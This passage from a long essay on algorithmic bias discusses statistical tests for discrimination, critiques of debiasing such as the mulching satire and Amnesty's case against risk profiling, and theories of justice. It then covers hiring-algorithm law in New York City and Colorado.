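The statistician Andrew Gelman replied in a blog post, *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms*, that if *x* is biased, then *ax + b* will be biased too. Suppose *x* is a supervisor's rating, supervisors rate women 5 points too low, and *a* is 2:

*a(x − 5) + b = (ax + b) − 5a*

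The formula contains no prejudice, but it doubles the effect of the supervisors' 5-point error, so women's scores will be 10 points too low. If the company knew the size of the error, it could debias the ratings by adding 5 points to women's ratings before using the formula, which would make the scores more accurate. As Gelman says, people usually don't know how large a bias is, but they may still be able to reduce it.

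The numbers *a* and *b* also depend on human choices. A reader of Gelman's post mentioned software that the University of Texas had used to evaluate applicants for its computer science doctorate. The software classed applicants' previous universities as "elite", "good" or "other", based on a survey of the department's staff. It could calculate every score correctly, and the scores would still reflect the staff's opinions about other universities.

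Gelman thinks Domingos is partly right. Bias is always relative to a model and a setting, and attempts to remove it can make things worse. For example, reweighting can cause a model to miss more cases of a disease. The credit-card example describes a real risk if the lender's records are accurate. But if the records understate how reliably women repay, the applicants who look better qualified may not actually be better qualified.

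Domingos has also suggested that human brains run a learning algorithm. Bridewell and colleagues combine this with the claim that algorithms cannot be biased, and get the absurd result that people cannot be biased either. To avoid this, they narrow the claim to say that a general learning algorithm has no social bias before it has seen any data. This is plausible, though they note it assumes that nothing built into the algorithm favours sorting people by traits such as race or sex. But banks and courts use trained models, so the narrower claim does not defend them against the charge of bias.

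To check a decision for bias, an auditor needs to compare people who are alike by some independent measure, such as men and women with the same sales figures. If their final scores differ systematically, the neutrality of the formula does not show that the decision is unbiased.

### "The groups get different results, so the system is biased"

People who distrust claims of neutrality sometimes mistakenly treat any disparity as proof of bias. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that differences in error rates often reveal more about the groups than about the quality of the decisions. In a hypothetical example from *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016), white drivers are of two easily distinguished types, with a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband. Black drivers have either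 a 1% or a 50% chance. Police search everyone whose chance is at least 10%, regardless of race, so they find contraband in about 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of black drivers.

If police stop 1,000 drivers of each race and 100 of them are of the high-risk type, these are the expected results:

| | White drivers | Black drivers |
|---|---|---|
| **Searched** | 100 | 100 |
| **Searches that find contraband** | 75 (75%) | 50 (50%) |
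| **Drivers without contraband** | 916 | 941 |
| **Searched without having contraband** | 25 (2.7%) | 50 (5.3%) |

In this example, police apply the same 10% standard to every driver. They are still nearly twice as likely to search an innocent Black driver as an innocent white one, and their searches of Black drivers succeed less often. The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing success rates, a method called an outcome test. Here the test would wrongly suggest that police search Black drivers on weaker evidence.

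Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality. Whether police apply the same standard depends on how they treat drivers at the margin, the least suspicious ones they would still search. Success rates and error rates are averages that also include drivers far from the margin, so they can differ even when the standard is the same.

In the COMPAS data, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel would therefore expect unequal false positive rates even from a court that used accurate risk estimates and the same cut-off for everyone. To equalise the rates, the court would have to apply a stricter cut-off to white defendants.

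They also warn that a group's false positive rate can fall while its situation gets worse. Suppose 800 Black defendants would not reoffend if released, and a court detains 200 of them, or 25%. Prosecutors then start charging minor drug offences, which brings in another 200 Black defendants. The court releases them all, and none reoffends. The false positive rate falls to 20%, although the only change is that more Black people face charges.

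Many people seem to accept that a disparity can be fair. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people about an imaginary system for detecting cancer in patients of two races. Participants preferred a combined system that was equally accurate for both races when models trained separately on each race were equally accurate, or when they had no information about the separate models' accuracy. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants often judged it fairer for the combined system to keep that difference. The researchers recruited partly through engineering mailing lists and data science groups, so the participants may not be typical of the public.

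#### When the base rates are themselves in doubt

The argument from infra-marginality depends on the risks being measured correctly. Suppose 20% of each of two groups reoffend, but police arrest 60% of the reoffenders in the first group and 90% in the second. The recorded rates will be 12% and 18%. A court that detains everyone with at least a 25% chance of rearrest is then harsher on the second group, because a 25% chance of rearrest means about a 42% chance of reoffending in the first group and 28% in the second.

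Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this and call label bias "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning". They suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, because the racial make-up of those arrests roughly matches victims' reports, whereas drug arrests disproportionately affect Black and Hispanic people. The objection is therefore weaker for the 21% and 12% figures than for ProPublica's, which were not limited to violent offences.

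Base rates can also be accurate and still result from injustice. Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that past discrimination helped produce the difference in reoffending, but they think it is misleading to call an algorithm unfair for detecting that difference accurately. They may be right about the algorithm, but that doesn't answer Green's objection to detaining people for a risk that discrimination helped create.

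#### A test that uses two rates

*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) combines the outcome test with a comparison of how often each group gets the decision. Applied to searches, the test finds discrimination if police search one group more often but find contraband in a smaller share of those searches. If both groups faced the same standard, police would normally search the group more likely to carry contraband more often, and a larger share of those searches would succeed. If a larger share of one group's searches fail even though police search that group more often, it must be facing a lower standard. In the example of the two types of driver, police search both races equally often, so the test does not find discrimination.

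The test assumes that as the risk rises, the share of people at that risk who belong to a given group only rises or only falls. It can fail if guilt is easier to judge in one group. Simoiu and colleagues describe police who search 71% of one group and 64% of another, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. These figures fit a city where police require a 30% chance of contraband to search someone in the first group and 35% in the second, but also one where the thresholds are 30% and 25%, so that police are discriminating against the second group.

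Gaebler and Goel checked the assumption against data on lending, law school admissions, bail and police stops, and found that it roughly held. They then applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies and found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people. So disparities can be strong evidence of discrimination if an auditor compares the right ones and checks the assumptions.

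An analyst can also explain away a disparity too easily. Suppose a lender refuses everyone in one neighbourhood, home to 80% of its Black applicants and 20% of its white ones, and accepts everyone else. It accepts 20% of Black applicants and 80% of white ones, but the acceptance rate within each neighbourhood is the same for both groups. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) points out that an analysis controlling for neighbourhood would find no discrimination, even if the lender had chosen the neighbourhood to exclude Black borrowers. Before adjusting for a factor, an analyst has to ask whether the institution was justified in using it.

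### Would a neutral definition help?

One way to fix loose usage is to define bias neutrally, as Danks and London do, and argue separately about whether a particular bias is objectionable. Edenberg and Wood agree that precision helps people find where a problem arises and how to correct it, but they object to making the word itself neutral. If bias is any deviation from a standard, no system will ever be free of it, and opponents of reform can treat a demand for unbiased algorithms as a demand for "round squares". People who make that demand usually want an end to racism, sexism and other prejudice, whether or not they understand the statistics.

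Edenberg and Wood also worry that tracing the source of a bias can help a company avoid responsibility. In 2022 Prisma Labs added "magic avatars" to its app Lensa, which turned users' photographs into digital portraits. One journalist, an Asian woman, got many topless or sexualised pictures, while her male colleagues were shown as astronauts and warriors. The company explained that the app's model, Stable Diffusion, was trained on unfiltered internet content and so reflected human biases. Edenberg and Wood reply that training a model on such material was a deliberate choice with predictable results. After the complaints, Prisma also made sexual images harder to generate, so it had some control over the app's output.

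This is a good example of deflection, but a neutral definition of "bias" had little to do with it. Prisma was talking about "societal biases", which is close to what its critics meant. Its excuse depended on where the bias came from, so it could have made the same excuse under any definition. A moral definition lets a company make a different excuse, that it isn't biased because nobody intended any harm.

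There are also good reasons to define "bias" neutrally. Ghosh and Wilson imagine a model that offers flu vaccine to older adults and young children first. It treats people differently by age, but a model that ignored age would be unfair to the people most at risk. They would use "bias" for the tendency and "harm" for its bad effects, so that researchers have to show the harm rather than assume it. They ask this only of researchers and don't mind if the public keeps using "bias" as a criticism. A neutral word also lets people agree on the size of a difference before they agree on whether it is unfair. For example, a company that denies treating women unfairly may still have to admit that it scores them 5 points too low.

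Edenberg and Wood are right that technical language can make a serious complaint sound naive. But they have not shown that neutral definitions cause this more often than moral ones do. Researchers can use the neutral sense in their measurements as long as they also explain what is wrong with the result. They should not correct members of the public who use "bias" to mean injustice.

### What a claim of bias has to state

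Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to explain which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. To be useful to someone who wants to fix the problem, a claim also has to identify the standard, the stage at which the bias arises and the people who can change it. Here is how two of the cases look when someone spells all this out:

| | Hospital software | Lensa's avatars |
|---|---|---|
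| **Standard** | Equally ill patients should get equal scores | Ordinary portraits should produce equally respectful pictures |
| **Group** | Black patients, compared with white patients | Women, especially Asian women, compared with men |
| **Stage** | The choice of future cost as the target | Training on unfiltered images, and the decision to build on that model |
| **Harm** | Fewer places in care programmes | Sexualised pictures that users had not asked for |
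| **Who can change it** | The manufacturer, and the hospitals that buy from it | Prisma Labs, and the developers of Stable Diffusion |

A person harmed by the software often can't supply all five. A rejected job applicant may suspect that an employer prefers men but have no way of knowing whether the fault lies in the labels, the model or the cut-off. Dismissing the complaint for that reason would be unreasonable, because the employer and its supplier have the records that could show where the fault lies.

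## The charge that talk of bias displaces justice and responsibility

A complaint about bias can identify the standard, the group, the harm and the people who could correct it, and still miss what is most wrong with a system. Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) reported that this had split reformers into two camps by the end of 2019. "Bias-fixers", who included most of the big technology companies, believed that better mathematics could rid AI of prejudice, while "bias-blockers" believed that AI had no place in some high-stakes decisions.

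A year earlier, in *The Seductive Diversion of ‘Solving’ Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the legal scholar Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum, who had helped classify bias in computer systems in 1996, criticised how universities and companies were taking up the subject. They argue that bias is a social problem, and that people who treat it as a computing problem lose sight of its causes. The hospital software that predicted costs is an example. Changing what it predicted could get more Black patients into care programmes, but did not address why hospitals had been spending less on them.

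They also think that reducing bias can cause harm. A company can make face recognition work better on women of colour by collecting more photographs of them, but that also makes those women easier to watch. How much this matters depends on whether the harm comes from the software's mistakes or from its correct results. More accurate software might have spared Porcha Woodruff her wrongful arrest, but it would only endanger a protester whom a repressive government wants to find.

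The critics' most serious complaint is that talk of bias crowds out other subjects. Admitting to bias can be "a strategic concession" for companies, because it treats the spread of AI as inevitable and limits debate to the details. Each gain in relative fairness then counts as a victory, even if it only changes who gets hurt, and hardly anyone asks whether the system should exist.

### The mulching audit

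*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) makes this complaint through satire. It imitates a research report on an invented company that grinds up elderly people for food. The company's software searches social media data for people over 60 with few friends, and drones collect them. Focus groups dislike the idea, so the company asks researchers to make the system fair, accountable and transparent.

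The researchers find that the software selects far more white men than anyone else. The engineers respond by adding data on 3,000 more people, mainly women, transgender people and people of colour. These are some of the results:

| | Selected before the audit | Selected after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| **White men (not transgender)** | 44.6% | 44.6% |
| **African-American women (not transgender)** | 11.2% | 51.1% |
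| **Latino transgender women** | 1.2% | 51.1% |
| **Range across all 30 groups** | 0.7% to 44.6% | 41.2% to 56.9% |

In this extreme case of levelling down, the gap between the most and least selected groups shrinks from 44 percentage points to 16, but no group is safer than before, and the average rate across the 30 groups rises from 9% to 50%.

Under the other improvements, the drone lists the variables behind its decision and gives its victim ten seconds to object. Relatives have 30 days to appeal, and if they win, the company offers them a replacement elderly person at a discount. The paper acknowledges only near the end that some readers may wonder "whether murdering the elderly might be morally obscene in principle".

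The joke shows that counting false positives makes sense only if acting on the true positives is acceptable. The researchers promise to compare false positives and false negatives but report only how many people in each group the software selects. They could hardly count false positives, because a false positive is someone the system should not have selected, and this system should not select anyone. ProPublica's comparison of COMPAS error rates likewise leaves open whether courts should detain people for crimes they may commit later.

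The satire shows that a system can pass an audit and still be indefensible. It doesn't show that audits are useless for systems with a legitimate purpose, such as deciding which patients need a nurse. A sequel, *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026), similarly satirizes efforts to align language models with many people's values at once. Its mulching model can be adapted to any society's values, including its views about which people to get rid of.

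### Five things that abstraction leaves out

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, explain how careful researchers can end up asking too narrow a question. Computer scientists learn to describe a system by its inputs and outputs and to ignore everything around it. This is what lets them use the same method to sort loan applicants and defendants. But fairness, the paper argues, is a property of institutions such as employment and criminal justice, and someone who looks for it in the software alone has made a category error. The paper describes five ways of going wrong, which it calls traps:

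| Trap | What designers leave out | How it might happen in a court |
|---|---|---|
| **Framing** | The people who act on the output | A developer guarantees equal treatment at a given cut-off, but judges follow the score only some of the time |
| **Portability** | Differences between settings | A court adopts software that suited another court with different problems |
| **Formalism** | Aspects of fairness that no formula captures | An audit compares detention rates but ignores whether defendants could challenge the evidence |
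| **Ripple effect** | Changes in behaviour and values once the software arrives | Judges give more weight to future danger than to rehabilitation, because only danger has a score |
| **Solutionism** | The option of using no software | Officials buy a tool to predict who will miss a hearing before finding out why people miss them |

Employment law shows why formulas can be inadequate. An employer who fires a woman because of her race breaks the law, but might lawfully fire her for another reason. The outcome is the same, so a measure of outcomes alone can't distinguish the two cases. Similarly, failing the four-fifths rule in US law only begins the argument. The employer can reply that its test is necessary for the job, and the applicant can reply that an equally good test would exclude fewer people.

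Selbst and colleagues want to keep using mathematics, but suggest that designers include at least one social element in what they model, such as the judge who reads the score. Stevenson and Doleac did this in their study of sentencing in Virginia, and found effects that nobody could have seen in the scores alone. Selbst and colleagues accept that the more closely a model fits one court, the less useful it is to any other, and that some settings may be too complicated to model at all.

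### Who defines the problem

In 2015 Facebook's software cancelled the accounts of hundreds of Indigenous North Americans because it did not recognise their names as real. Training it on more Indigenous names would probably have reduced the errors. Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, agree that this approach is "not wrong", but they point out that it skips prior questions, such as who decides what a real name is and whether Facebook needs a real-name policy. They think researchers should ask less about bias and more about power.

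Miceli and colleagues' main example is data labellers, whose opinions much research treats as a source of bias to control. They interviewed labellers in Venezuela and Argentina. Melba, a retired Venezuelan, had a monthly pension worth one US dollar, and the Argentinian workers earned about $1.80 an hour. Clients and managers decide what the labels mean, and online platforms can ban workers who do not follow instructions, so a worker who thinks a category makes no sense has good reason to keep quiet. Researchers who attribute a bad label to the worker's prejudices may be blaming the person with the least control over it.

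Miceli and colleagues overstate their case when they write that data never represent an absolute truth. A missed loan payment is a fact, even though somebody chose to record it. But they concede that debiasing sometimes reduces harm, and their practical proposal is modest. They want the documents that accompany datasets to record who chose the categories, who paid for the labels and under what conditions people worked.

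Agathe Balayn and Seda Gürses made a similar argument about public policy in *Beyond Debiasing*, a 2021 report for the campaign network European Digital Rights. They criticized European policymakers for promoting debiasing as a remedy for inequality. Technology companies do the design work that debiasing requires, so a law that relies on it leaves them to define the problem as well as solve it. Such a law also leaves out the companies' growing control of the computing infrastructure that public services depend on.

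### The case against deciding by prediction

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) instead judges systems by what their developers promise. It defines predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict an individual's future and making a decision about that person based on the prediction. COMPAS fits this definition, but software that sends police patrols to particular streets does not, because it makes no decision about an individual.

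They introduce the idea with a fictional state that abolishes the minimum driving age and instead requires teenagers to pass a driving test and a statistical assessment of their accident risk. Wealth and neighbourhood predict accidents, so poorer teenagers are less likely to qualify. Families cannot plan because nobody knows when a child will qualify, and those who fail do not know why. An age limit is a much cruder way to predict accidents, but everyone can understand it and eventually meets it.

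The paper's authors reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 uses of predictive optimization, and examined eight of the most consequential. They identify seven recurring flaws. Three are by now familiar: the target may be a poor stand-in for the real goal, the model may work less well for some groups, and the people it misjudges may have no way to appeal. The other four are these:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a weather forecast, because umbrellas don't affect the rain. But if a court sets a higher bail because it expects a defendant to reoffend, the higher bail can make reoffending more likely.
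- The population may differ from the training data. Developers built the Public Safety Assessment, another pretrial risk score, with 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so its thresholds lead courts to detain too many people.
- The outcome may be hard to predict. Epic, a health software company, said its tool for predicting sepsis had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who develops the condition above a random patient who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5.) A later study found 0.63.
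- People respond to the system. A proposed US score would have given kidneys to the patients likely to live longest after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of a transplant, which gave people less reason to look after their kidneys. This was one reason for rejecting the proposal.

Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless their developers can answer all seven objections. Campaigners now have to prove that each new system does harm. Wang and colleagues would shift the burden of proof to the developers, although they ask less of a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday.

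The evidence for this is uneven. The eight cases are not a random sample. For Velogica, a life insurance tool, the evidence for all seven flaws is partial or circumstantial, which may be partly because companies disclose so little. Limited evidence is a good reason to demand a justification before using a system, but a weaker reason to assume that the system fails. More capable models might also improve some of the predictions, but courts would still have to decide what to do with them, and defendants would still need a way to challenge them.

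Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (June 2026) goes further and calls for a ban on risk profiling in law enforcement, social security and migration. It defines risk profiling as estimating how likely people are to break a law or rule. The ban would cover simple hand-written rules as well as machine learning, and would apply even if an official made the final decision. Amnesty surveyed 133 academic publications and argues that records of past offences reflect past discrimination, so a profile built on them singles out groups who have already suffered it. It adds that human rights law allows such unequal treatment only with a strong justification, and that governments have little evidence that profiling reduces offences. Amnesty therefore considers profiling discriminatory by nature.

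In the report, Amnesty criticises a Dutch organisation, Algorithm Audit, for trying to test profiles statistically. The Dutch student finance agency had used three criteria to select students for checks on whether they lived away from their parents: age, type of education and distance from the parents' home. Algorithm Audit found no statistical support for the first two. Distance helped predict misuse, but it was so closely tied to migration background that the auditors considered it inappropriate too. Amnesty thinks the auditors should have rejected all three at the outset, because the agency had no record of why it chose them.

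Amnesty International also says that a simple correlation reveals nothing meaningful about the likelihood that someone will break a rule. As a statement about statistics, this is wrong. Suppose that two groups are the same size and that random checks find fraud in 10% of households in one and 5% in the other. Belonging to the first group does then make fraud more likely. But consider what an agency gains by using this fact to plan 1,000 visits:

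| | Fraud cases found | Innocent households visited, first group | Innocent households visited, second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random selection** | 75 | 450 | 475 |
| **First group only** | 100 | 900 | 0 |

Profiling finds 25 more cases, but inspectors visit twice as many innocent households in the first group. People can object to that even if the correlation is real, and that objection is a better argument than denying the correlation. Amnesty recommends random selection instead.

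### One tenant score, three theories of justice

Critics who want to discuss justice instead of bias need an account of what justice requires. Philosophers have offered several, and these can lead to different judgments about a system that passes the usual tests for bias. Suppose a company sells almost every landlord in a city a score that predicts missed rent. The score wrongly flags 10% of reliable applicants and misses 20% of unreliable ones, and these rates are the same for Black and white applicants.

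John Rawls held that justice applies first to the "basic structure" of society, the main institutions that distribute rights, opportunities and wealth. One landlord's software would hardly count as part of that structure, but a score that nearly all landlords use helps determine who can live in the city. If three landlords make independent mistakes and each wrongly refuses 10% of reliable applicants, the chance that all three refuse the same reliable person is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If all three use the same score and cut-off, with the same 10% error rate, the chance is one in ten.

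Rawls also held that inequalities of income and wealth must work to the greatest benefit of the worst off. A follower of Rawls might accept the score if it reduced landlords' losses and so lowered rents for the poorest tenants, but not if it mostly kept them out of decent housing, even with equal error rates.

Relational egalitarians, such as the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, think the point of equality is for people to live together as equals, without domination or contempt. They would look at how the score affects the way landlords and applicants treat each other. Applicants may have to hand over years of bank records to landlords who disclose nothing, and get no explanation when they are refused a home. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, makes this kind of complaint about hiring software. Some employers make applicants for shop and call-centre jobs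 record videos for a computer to assess, or play a game that tests how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. One video tool scored the same recording much higher after journalists added a bookshelf to the background. Narayanan thinks such tools demean applicants even if they treat every race and sex alike, and notes that the engineers who build them seldom have to take such tests.

In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Iris Marion Young describes Sandy, a single mother who has to move out because a developer is converting her building. She finds a flat but can't afford the deposit of three months' rent. Nobody has broken a rule or treated her with malice. Young calls this structural injustice, in which many people pursue ordinary aims within accepted rules and together leave others at risk of losing something as basic as a home. She would first ask why homes are so scarce and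 why so many people can't be sure of paying the rent, problems that would remain even if tenant scores were perfectly accurate.

Most fairness measures treat race as a fixed attribute, like height. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that race is partly a product of institutions, which would include segregated housing. An auditor who compares Black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood may therefore leave out part of the effect of race. Zajko (2020), in *Conservative AI and social inequality*, writes that sociologists have long studied how inequality reproduces itself, using more specific terms than "bias".

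The theories also imply different remedies. An appeals office where applicants could question their scores would address much of the relational complaint without adding any homes. A large building programme might end the shortage that worries Young but leave applicants just as humiliated.

### Who answers for the decision

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), long before the current debate, Nissenbaum described the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a system that none of them seems responsible for what it does. She also described the habit of blaming the computer. "The data were biased" is a newer version of that excuse. It may be true, as it was of Lensa's sexualised portraits, but people chose the data and decided that the product was ready to sell.

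Buying software can obscure this further. Wang and colleagues point out that public agencies often don't notice they are handing policy decisions to the supplier. A court that relies on COMPAS also relies on a private company's decision about what to count as risk. Rearrest within two years is one possible definition, but a legislature might have preferred another, such as arrest for a violent crime. If nobody debates the choice, voters have no one to hold responsible for it. Narayanan sees the same problem in organ transplants, where algorithms have prioritised maximising total benefit over other moral considerations, with little public awareness.

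Responsibility can also move back and forth between the supplier and the official. Narayanan describes suppliers who promise full automation and then, when errors emerge, point to fine print that says a human must always make the final decision. An official who has hundreds of cases and no explanation of the scores will struggle to catch those errors, but can be held responsible for them because he or she signed the decision letter.

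Blaming society for a disparity can obscure who is responsible, just as blaming data can. If centuries of injustice explain the disparity, a company can reply that no single firm could have avoided it. Wang and colleagues leave out objections to whole institutions, such as the criminal justice system, partly because a manager can dismiss them as somebody else's problem. A manager can't dismiss the charge that a product doesn't work as advertised in that way.

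Young tried to solve this by separating two kinds of responsibility. People who commit a particular wrong are liable for it. Everyone who takes part in an unjust structure also shares a duty to work with others to change it, and those with more power should do more. A company that knowingly sold landlords an inaccurate tenant score would be liable. Landlords who used an accurate one would not be to blame for the housing shortage, but they would still share a duty to help address it. A duty shared by millions is hard to enforce, though, and people who ask who is responsible usually want enforcement.

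### In defence of measuring bias

It is hard to test whether talk of bias crowds out better questions, because the answer depends on what people would otherwise have done. Narayanan came to think that the fairness movement had prevented little harm, but he is unsure whether it makes matters worse or is merely ineffective. He calls algorithmic fairness in hiring "a bandage for a bandage", because he sees the screening software itself as a distraction from the deeper problem of broken hiring processes. Suppliers advertise their bias audits but, as far as he knows, have never let outsiders check whether the tools can identify good workers. But he credits public pressure over discrimination with some real changes. Facebook altered how it delivers advertisements, Amazon scrapped its recruiting tool, and a British police force revised software that had flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods.

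Research on bias can also help people who want to stop a technology. In June 2020 IBM announced it would no longer sell general-purpose face recognition, and Amazon suspended police use of its own product for a year. Protests over the police killing of George Floyd strongly influenced the timing, but studies such as *Gender Shades* had given campaigners evidence. Britain's Home Office, however, responded to unequal error rates by buying a new algorithm, as Powles and Nissenbaum would have expected.

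In *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020), Rediet Abebe and colleagues defend technical work without claiming that it can solve social problems. Such work can measure a problem and force officials to state exactly what they are trying to achieve. It can show that a proposed technical fix won't work, as the impossibility theorem did for attempts to satisfy every fairness measure at once. It can also draw new attention to an old injustice. Unequal medical care for Black Americans was well known before the 2019 hospital study, which measured one of its effects and identified a decision that somebody could change.

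*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, offers a stronger defence, arguing that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. A manager who turns down a woman can say that another candidate had more experience. She will find that hard to disprove, and even the manager may not know the real reason. An investigator can look up what a model predicts and which records it learned from, then change an applicant's details and run it again. Collier's test at St George's was an early example.

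They add the condition that the law must make institutions keep these records and open them to inspection. Collier worked at the medical school and could ask for a demonstration. Defendants cannot do that with COMPAS, and Wang and colleagues cite research finding that even experts struggle to understand it. So this defence of algorithms depends on who controls the evidence, which is the question Miceli and colleagues want researchers to ask.

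Refusing an algorithm can also leave people with something worse. In 2018, Kleinberg and other colleagues published a simulation of bail decisions, which Narayanan discusses. It estimated that a court using algorithmic predictions could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime, or cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as before. Either way, it could also reduce racial disparities. Real judges don't always follow predictions, as Kentucky found, but critics who would keep the software out of court have to explain why defendants are better off without it. The same question arises where caseworkers took over again from Smart Check.

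One answer is that an institution can change the decision as well as the method. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. They concluded that even a short detention does such serious harm that no existing tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify it. This is compatible with the simulation, and both findings support jailing far fewer people. But the simulation starts from the current balance between crime and detention. Stevenson and Mayson suggest that this balance is badly wrong, which a comparison of algorithms with judges would not have revealed.

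People disagree about justice, the critics' preferred term, at least as much as they disagree about bias. In 2016 Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery based on cost. In some cities the choice followed old patterns of segregation, and an investigation found that the service reached over double the share of white residents that it did of Black residents. Narayanan thinks this was unjust, but does not think scholars can settle how much a delivery company must do to correct the effects of the country's history. He would leave that to democratic politics, though he notes that redistribution is unpopular with the American public.

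A complaint about bias can succeed where a broader demand for justice would stall. People who disagree about redistribution may still agree that an employer shouldn't mark applicants down for being women, and a court can stop the practice without choosing between Rawls's and Young's theories of justice.

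## How law and politics define AI bias

A law against biased software has to define bias, and the definition determines who must do what. The employer in the earlier example, whose model gave women lower scores because of their career breaks, never intended to treat women worse. A rejected woman probably has no case under a law that covers only intentional discrimination, but under a law that covers unequal results, the employer has to justify the model. Some newer laws mainly require the employer to tell her that software scored her. Some officials now use "bias" to mean deliberate attempts to correct such differences.

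### The four-fifths rule

US federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 as a rule of thumb for deciding when a difference in hiring rates deserves attention. If a group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate, that generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. The rule can be applied to *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a Supreme Court case about a written test that Connecticut gave to state employees who wanted to become supervisors. The state then chose among those who passed.

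| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passed the test** | 26 / 48 = 54.2% | 206 / 259 = 79.5% | 0.68 |
| **Promoted** | 11 / 48 = 22.9% | 35 / 259 = 13.5% | 1.70 |

The test failed the rule, but the state argued that it had ultimately promoted a larger share of Black candidates than of white candidates. The Court held that this was no defence, because the law protects each person from a discriminatory barrier, not just the group from a worse overall result. An employer therefore can't excuse a biased résumé screener by favouring the disadvantaged group at the interview stage.

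The rule is crude even apart from the problems with small samples. If a screener passes 95% of men and 90% of women, the ratio of selection rates is about 0.95, so the rule would not flag it. But the screener rejects women at twice the rate of men. When nearly everyone passes, the ratio of selection rates stays close to 1 even if one group is rejected much more often than the other.

### New York City's audits

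Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor calculate these ratios every year by sex, race, and the two combined. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish a summary and notify applicants before using the tool.

An audit of the career-break model would find that it accepted 90% of men and 30% of women, a ratio of 0.33. The city's law would require the employer to publish that figure but not to change the model, because the law sets no minimum ratio. It also doesn't require ratios for age or disability.

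Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override a human's conclusion. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered, and an employer that expects a bad ratio has a reason to conclude that its tool isn't covered.

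*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. But the city has relied mostly on complaints to enforce the law, and it received two in the law's first two years. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

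### Colorado changes its mind

Colorado's more ambitious 2024 act would have required developers and users of "high-risk" AI to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact. Employers, lenders and others would have had to assess their systems regularly for this risk. The legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler), and a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The governor signed a replacement on 14 May, so the duty of care never took effect.

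The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a pending challenge by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, could still delay it. The new act covers education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, but not bail or sentencing. It has exemptions for some insurers and health providers. The act applies when software "materially influences" a decision, meaning the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result.

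An employer who uses such software must give notice beforehand, though a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against the applicant, the employer has 30 days to describe in plain language the decision and the software's role in it. The applicant can then ask to correct inaccurate personal data and to have the decision reviewed by a trained person with authority to change it, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Developers must tell employers the system's intended uses, known limitations and the categories of data behind it. The state attorney general must adopt more detailed rules by 1 January 2027.

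These rights would help someone whose file contains the wrong dates of employment, but they would do little for a woman whose career break is recorded correctly. The act does not let her correct a score or a prediction, and it does not require the employer to compare how men and women score. She would learn that software had scored her, but not that it had scored most other women the same way. The 2024 act also provided for notice, correction and appeal, so the main change is that no one is now required to look for such patterns.

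Discrimination remains illegal under Colorado's older laws, and the new act makes some lawsuits easier. Using software is not a defence, and courts must decide how much of the fault lies with the developer and how much with the employer. A developer can't use a contract to make its customer pay for the developer's own discrimination. But only the attorney general can enforce the notice and correction duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the violation. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

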